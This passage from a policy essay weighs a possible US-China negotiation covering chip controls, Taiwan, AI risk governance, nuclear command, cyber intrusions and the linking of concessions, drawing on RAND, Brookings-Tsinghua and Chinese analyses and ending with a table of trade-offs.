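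The plan is weakest on chips, because it does not say which fields are "most essential." Mazarr himself described this difficulty in an earlier essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry*. Washington first presented its controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence," meaning strict protection for a few goods, but kept adding goods as China found ways around the controls. The controls would probably keep expanding under a new promise that did not list the goods covered.

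On Taiwan, Washington would say that it neither supports independence nor opposes peaceful unification. Beijing would say that it would use force only in the extreme cases named in its Anti-Secession Law. Each would tell the other in advance about military maneuvers and arms sales. Washington has promised Taiwan not to consult Beijing about arms sales. Giving notice is not quite the same as consulting, but Beijing would have good reason to turn the notice into a negotiation.

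Mazarr and colleagues also found that the two countries mean different things by the status quo over Taiwan. Washington means that nothing changes by force, while Beijing means steady movement toward unification, so a joint promise to preserve it would commit them to different things. American experts also disagree about what Washington should want. Workshops that Brookings held with RAND's China center produced policy papers on options ranging from limiting American commitments to Taiwan to stating openly that the United States would defend it.

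### Common ground in official texts

Negotiators could instead begin with subjects on which the two countries already agree. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers on new models. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or kind of rule each discussed. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their own differences by discussion.

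| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing officials, companies and experts together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; systems that nobody can explain | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
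| Weak | Privacy | Controls on data and computing power; disclosure; liability; risk assessments; pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on matters that require neither country to give up much. Controls on computing power, which a cap on AI training would require, are in the bottom row.

Even where the United States and China moderately agree about a risk, they may test for it differently. One 2024 version of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. A Chinese think tank that tests models put hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model gives forbidden answers. Biden's executive order on AI addressed how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. A model could pass the first kind of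 test and fail one that measured this added help, so officials who exchanged only scores would learn very little.

The sample also limits what the study can show about the governments. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, so the study partly compares Chinese firms with an administration that has left office.

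Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities and keep those models from terrorists and criminals. They would leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) similarly want a practical, technical exchange that does not treat AI as an arms control problem.

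Scott Bessent described the purpose of the AI talks in May as keeping powerful models from criminals. That is harder to agree on than it sounds, because China's best companies publish their models' weights and Beijing would have to ask them to withhold those of their strongest models. They would lose much of their influence abroad, while American companies that sell access to closed models would lose far less.

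### What unofficial talks have produced

Experts from the two countries have discussed these subjects for longer than their governments have. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). These are known as Track II talks, in which the participants do not represent their governments. David Edelman, an American participant, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can take up the ideas or disown them. He says the talks have survived because of mutual interest, not trust.

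Early on, the two teams of experts found that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms and could not be sure what the other side meant. They therefore wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025). Brookings also lists agreement on human control over nuclear decisions among the results. Biden and Xi made a similar promise in Lima, but it is hard to know how much the experts contributed to it.

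CISS (2026), the Tsinghua center that runs the Chinese side, reports that more than 40 people worked on terms for "loss of control" and on ways to rank AI risks at the latest round, in Munich in February 2026. Officials still have to define an AI incident for the new channel, and they could start from this work.

Ryan Hass, a former White House official who also takes part in the Brookings talks, says in the same podcast that the official 2024 meeting in Geneva was "shambolic" because the diplomats had not prepared for it.

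Experts find it easier to agree than governments do because they do not have to carry out what they sign. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects several joint statements by scientists and includes a 2023 call for leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither government is known to have required this.

### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

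In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first or racing ahead. Trump and Xi used the term much more broadly in May 2026, when they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." The White House added that the relationship would be based on "fairness and reciprocity."

In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang gave China's interpretation, which is that cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, competition should stay within proper limits, differences should be manageable, and both countries should be able to expect peace. He said this requires each country to respect the other's core interests, political system and "right to development."

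On this reading, withholding chips is itself a threat to stability because it violates the right to development, just as arms sales to Taiwan violate a core interest. A Chinese negotiator could therefore insist on discussing chipmaking machines as a stability issue, and an American negotiator could refuse by calling them a national security matter. Wang's explanation of the phrase leaves out nuclear arsenals and hacking, which would be among the top concerns under the older meaning.

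The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers it significant that Trump accepted Beijing's framework, even while interpreting it differently. A scholar at Fudan University expects the new wording to "dilute the narrative of competition." Harding, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants Washington to define stability as the absence of Chinese coercion. Chinese pressure on Taiwan, rather than American arms sales to the island, would then count as the breach.

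So far both governments have gained from leaving the phrase "strategic stability" vague. But in Shenzhen they agreed to prepare a plan for it, and the drafters will have to decide whether to include chips and Taiwan.

### What China asks for

Chinese officials want talks between equals. Wang quoted Xi as saying that "equal-footed consultation" is the only right way to handle trade disputes. Bessent said in May that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead." Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) nevertheless calls his remarks the first public American admission that China is a peer competitor. Each government can evidently tell its own public that it is negotiating from the position it wants, China as an equal and the United States as the leader.

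According to the same Fudan article, licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips did not satisfy Beijing because the requirement to test the chips in the United States raised fears of tampering, and because accepting Washington's terms could amount to recognizing American authority over China's supply chain. The Fudan researchers think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. They call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity, but expect consultations in stages and no sudden end to the controls.

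Lu Chuanying, who wrote the Chinese paper on technology for Mazarr and colleagues, argues that China's drive for self-reliance is largely a reaction to American pressure. He says China aims to keep functioning under sanctions by using second-best substitutes. If he is right, a believable promise to lift controls should weaken the drive. But Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s suggests that it either does not believe such promises or now wants its own industry for other reasons.

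On nuclear weapons, Chinese scholars are more cautious than the RAND plan. Sun Chenghao, a contributor to the report by Xiao and colleagues, writes that secrecy, mistrust and verification problems make openness unlikely soon. He would build on the Lima statement by inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and by examining each step of a nuclear decision for risks from AI. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, likewise argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

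These Chinese proposals are much clearer about what Washington should stop doing than about what Beijing would give up. Beijing may still have concessions to offer, since few negotiators announce them in advance. But American opponents of a wide negotiation can easily ask what the United States would get in return.

### Objections to a wide negotiation

Some opponents think the conflict goes too deep for talks to end. In *Avoiding U.S.-China Competition Is Futile*, Heath and Thompson (2018) argue that proposals to defuse the competition leave its structural causes in place. Their argument counts against a grand settlement but not against all negotiation. They also warn that needlessly aggressive policies would be dangerous, and they want Washington to manage the rivalry at a lower intensity, much as Mazarr and his co-authors do.

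According to a history of rivalries that Thompson also co-wrote, which Mazarr cites in Engelsberg Ideas, only three great-power rivalries since 1816 lasted a century, and the average was about 60 years. Mazarr also cites a RAND study that lists seven ways rivalries have ended, including defeat in war, revolution and the rise of a more threatening third country. Only one of the seven, a country deciding that easing the rivalry serves its own interests, seems to leave much room for negotiation.

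Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, and Matt Pottinger, who directed Asia policy in Trump's first White House, would rather increase pressure on China. Mazarr says they believe that communist dictatorships become more aggressive when they feel comfortable and consider reform only when they are desperate. He answers that American pressure on Japan in 1940 and 1941 led to war. He also argues that Soviet reform came mainly from decades of falling confidence in the economy, and that Ronald Reagan's hard line strengthened hard-liners in Moscow. Still, the INF Treaty followed within a few years of that hard line, so pressure did not rule out an agreement.

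A more practical objection is that China could use the talks to gain time. Liu thinks Beijing can afford to buy American goods if it gets time, predictability and recognition in return. Harding warns against trading lasting American advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. He doubts that AI rules would restrain China if nobody could verify or enforce them, and wants China to keep its earlier promises before Washington makes new deals.

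Delay would not obviously favor China, because both countries are using the truce to become less dependent on each other. Harding's point about unverifiable rules is harder to answer, because China's record on commercial hacking supports it.

Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, also objects to linking Taiwan to other talks. Beijing could offer to hold a meeting or put off new limits on rare earths if Washington delayed an arms sale to Taiwan. If the sale went ahead, Beijing could retaliate in another field, as it has before by suspending military and nuclear talks because of disputes over Taiwan.

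If the failure of one part would end a whole deal, each added subject makes collapse more likely. Suppose a package has six parts, each with an independent 90% chance of surviving the year. The whole package has only a 53% chance of surviving. If the six parts were separate agreements with the same odds, an average of 5.4 would survive.

### The case for linking issues

Supporters of linkage can reply that linked agreements are more likely to last, because a government that breaks one loses the benefits of all the others. If linkage raised each agreement's chance of survival from 90% to 98%, the whole package would have an 89% chance of surviving, and linking the agreements would preserve about as many of them on average as keeping them separate. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large.

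Linkage can also make a deal possible where separate talks would fail. Suppose a Chinese withdrawal from the networks of American power companies is worth 5 points to Washington, and Beijing would lose 3 points by agreeing to it. Relief from some chip controls is worth 5 points to Beijing, and Washington would lose 3 by granting it. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but if they exchange the two, each gains 2 points overall. SALT worked partly this way, since Washington would not limit missile defenses without limits on offensive missiles too.

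The exchange works only if each side can see that the other has kept its side of the deal. Hackers can leave a network and quietly return days later, so Washington would have to spread the chip deliveries over enough time for American companies to check their networks.

Mazarr and colleagues at RAND offer another reason to take on the main disputes. They think joint projects on shared concerns such as climate change or pandemics will stay small, or collapse, while the two countries remain close to conflict over Taiwan and technology. Analysts often suggest starting with such projects in the hope that cooperation will spread.

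These disputes affect each other even when nobody links them on purpose. Harding cites press reports from July that China's promised purchase of Boeing aircraft was in trouble because Beijing feared depending on support that Washington could later restrict. Years of American technology controls had made a Chinese buyer wary even of aircraft, which were supposed to be one of the easy subjects.

It would therefore make sense for negotiators to link concessions to one another in a bargain but keep crisis lines and incident reports out of it, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline.

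The negotiation could cover the items below. The United States and China can make promises about hacking and nuclear command without any other government's consent, but these are nearly impossible to check. Chip deliveries and military exercises are much easier to observe, but agreements on them soon involve other governments.

| Item | The United States would give | China would give | Can the other side check? | Who else must consent? |
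|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | Prompt warnings about American models | Prompt warnings about Chinese models | Partly; victims may notice what a government fails to report | No other government, but companies must report |
| Dangerous models | Test methods and advice on security | Tests for misuse, and perhaps fewer published weights | Partly; anyone can test published models | Other countries with advanced developers, eventually |
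| Attacks on power, water and hospitals | No peacetime intrusions | Withdrawal from American networks | Poorly, through intelligence and network searches | No one |
| AI in nuclear command | Human control over warnings as well as launches | The same | No, unless both open secret systems | No one; Russia in a three-way version |
| Nuclear forces | Acceptance of China's ability to retaliate, with limits on missile defense | Limits on new warheads and more openness | Launchers partly; hidden warheads poorly | Probably Russia |
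| Chips and rare earths | A fixed list of controls and staged licenses | Steady mineral exports | Deliveries yes; military use of chips poorly | The Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking machines; Taiwan for some chips |
| Limits on AI training | A ceiling on its largest projects | The same | Partly, with inspectors and new equipment | Other countries with many chips |
| Taiwan | Assurances on independence and restraint in arms sales | Fewer exercises and assurances on the use of force | Exercises and arms deliveries yes; intentions no | Taiwan for any change in its own policy; Congress for changes in American law |
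| Basic science | Open fields for joint research | The same | Mostly, through visas, grants and publications | Universities |
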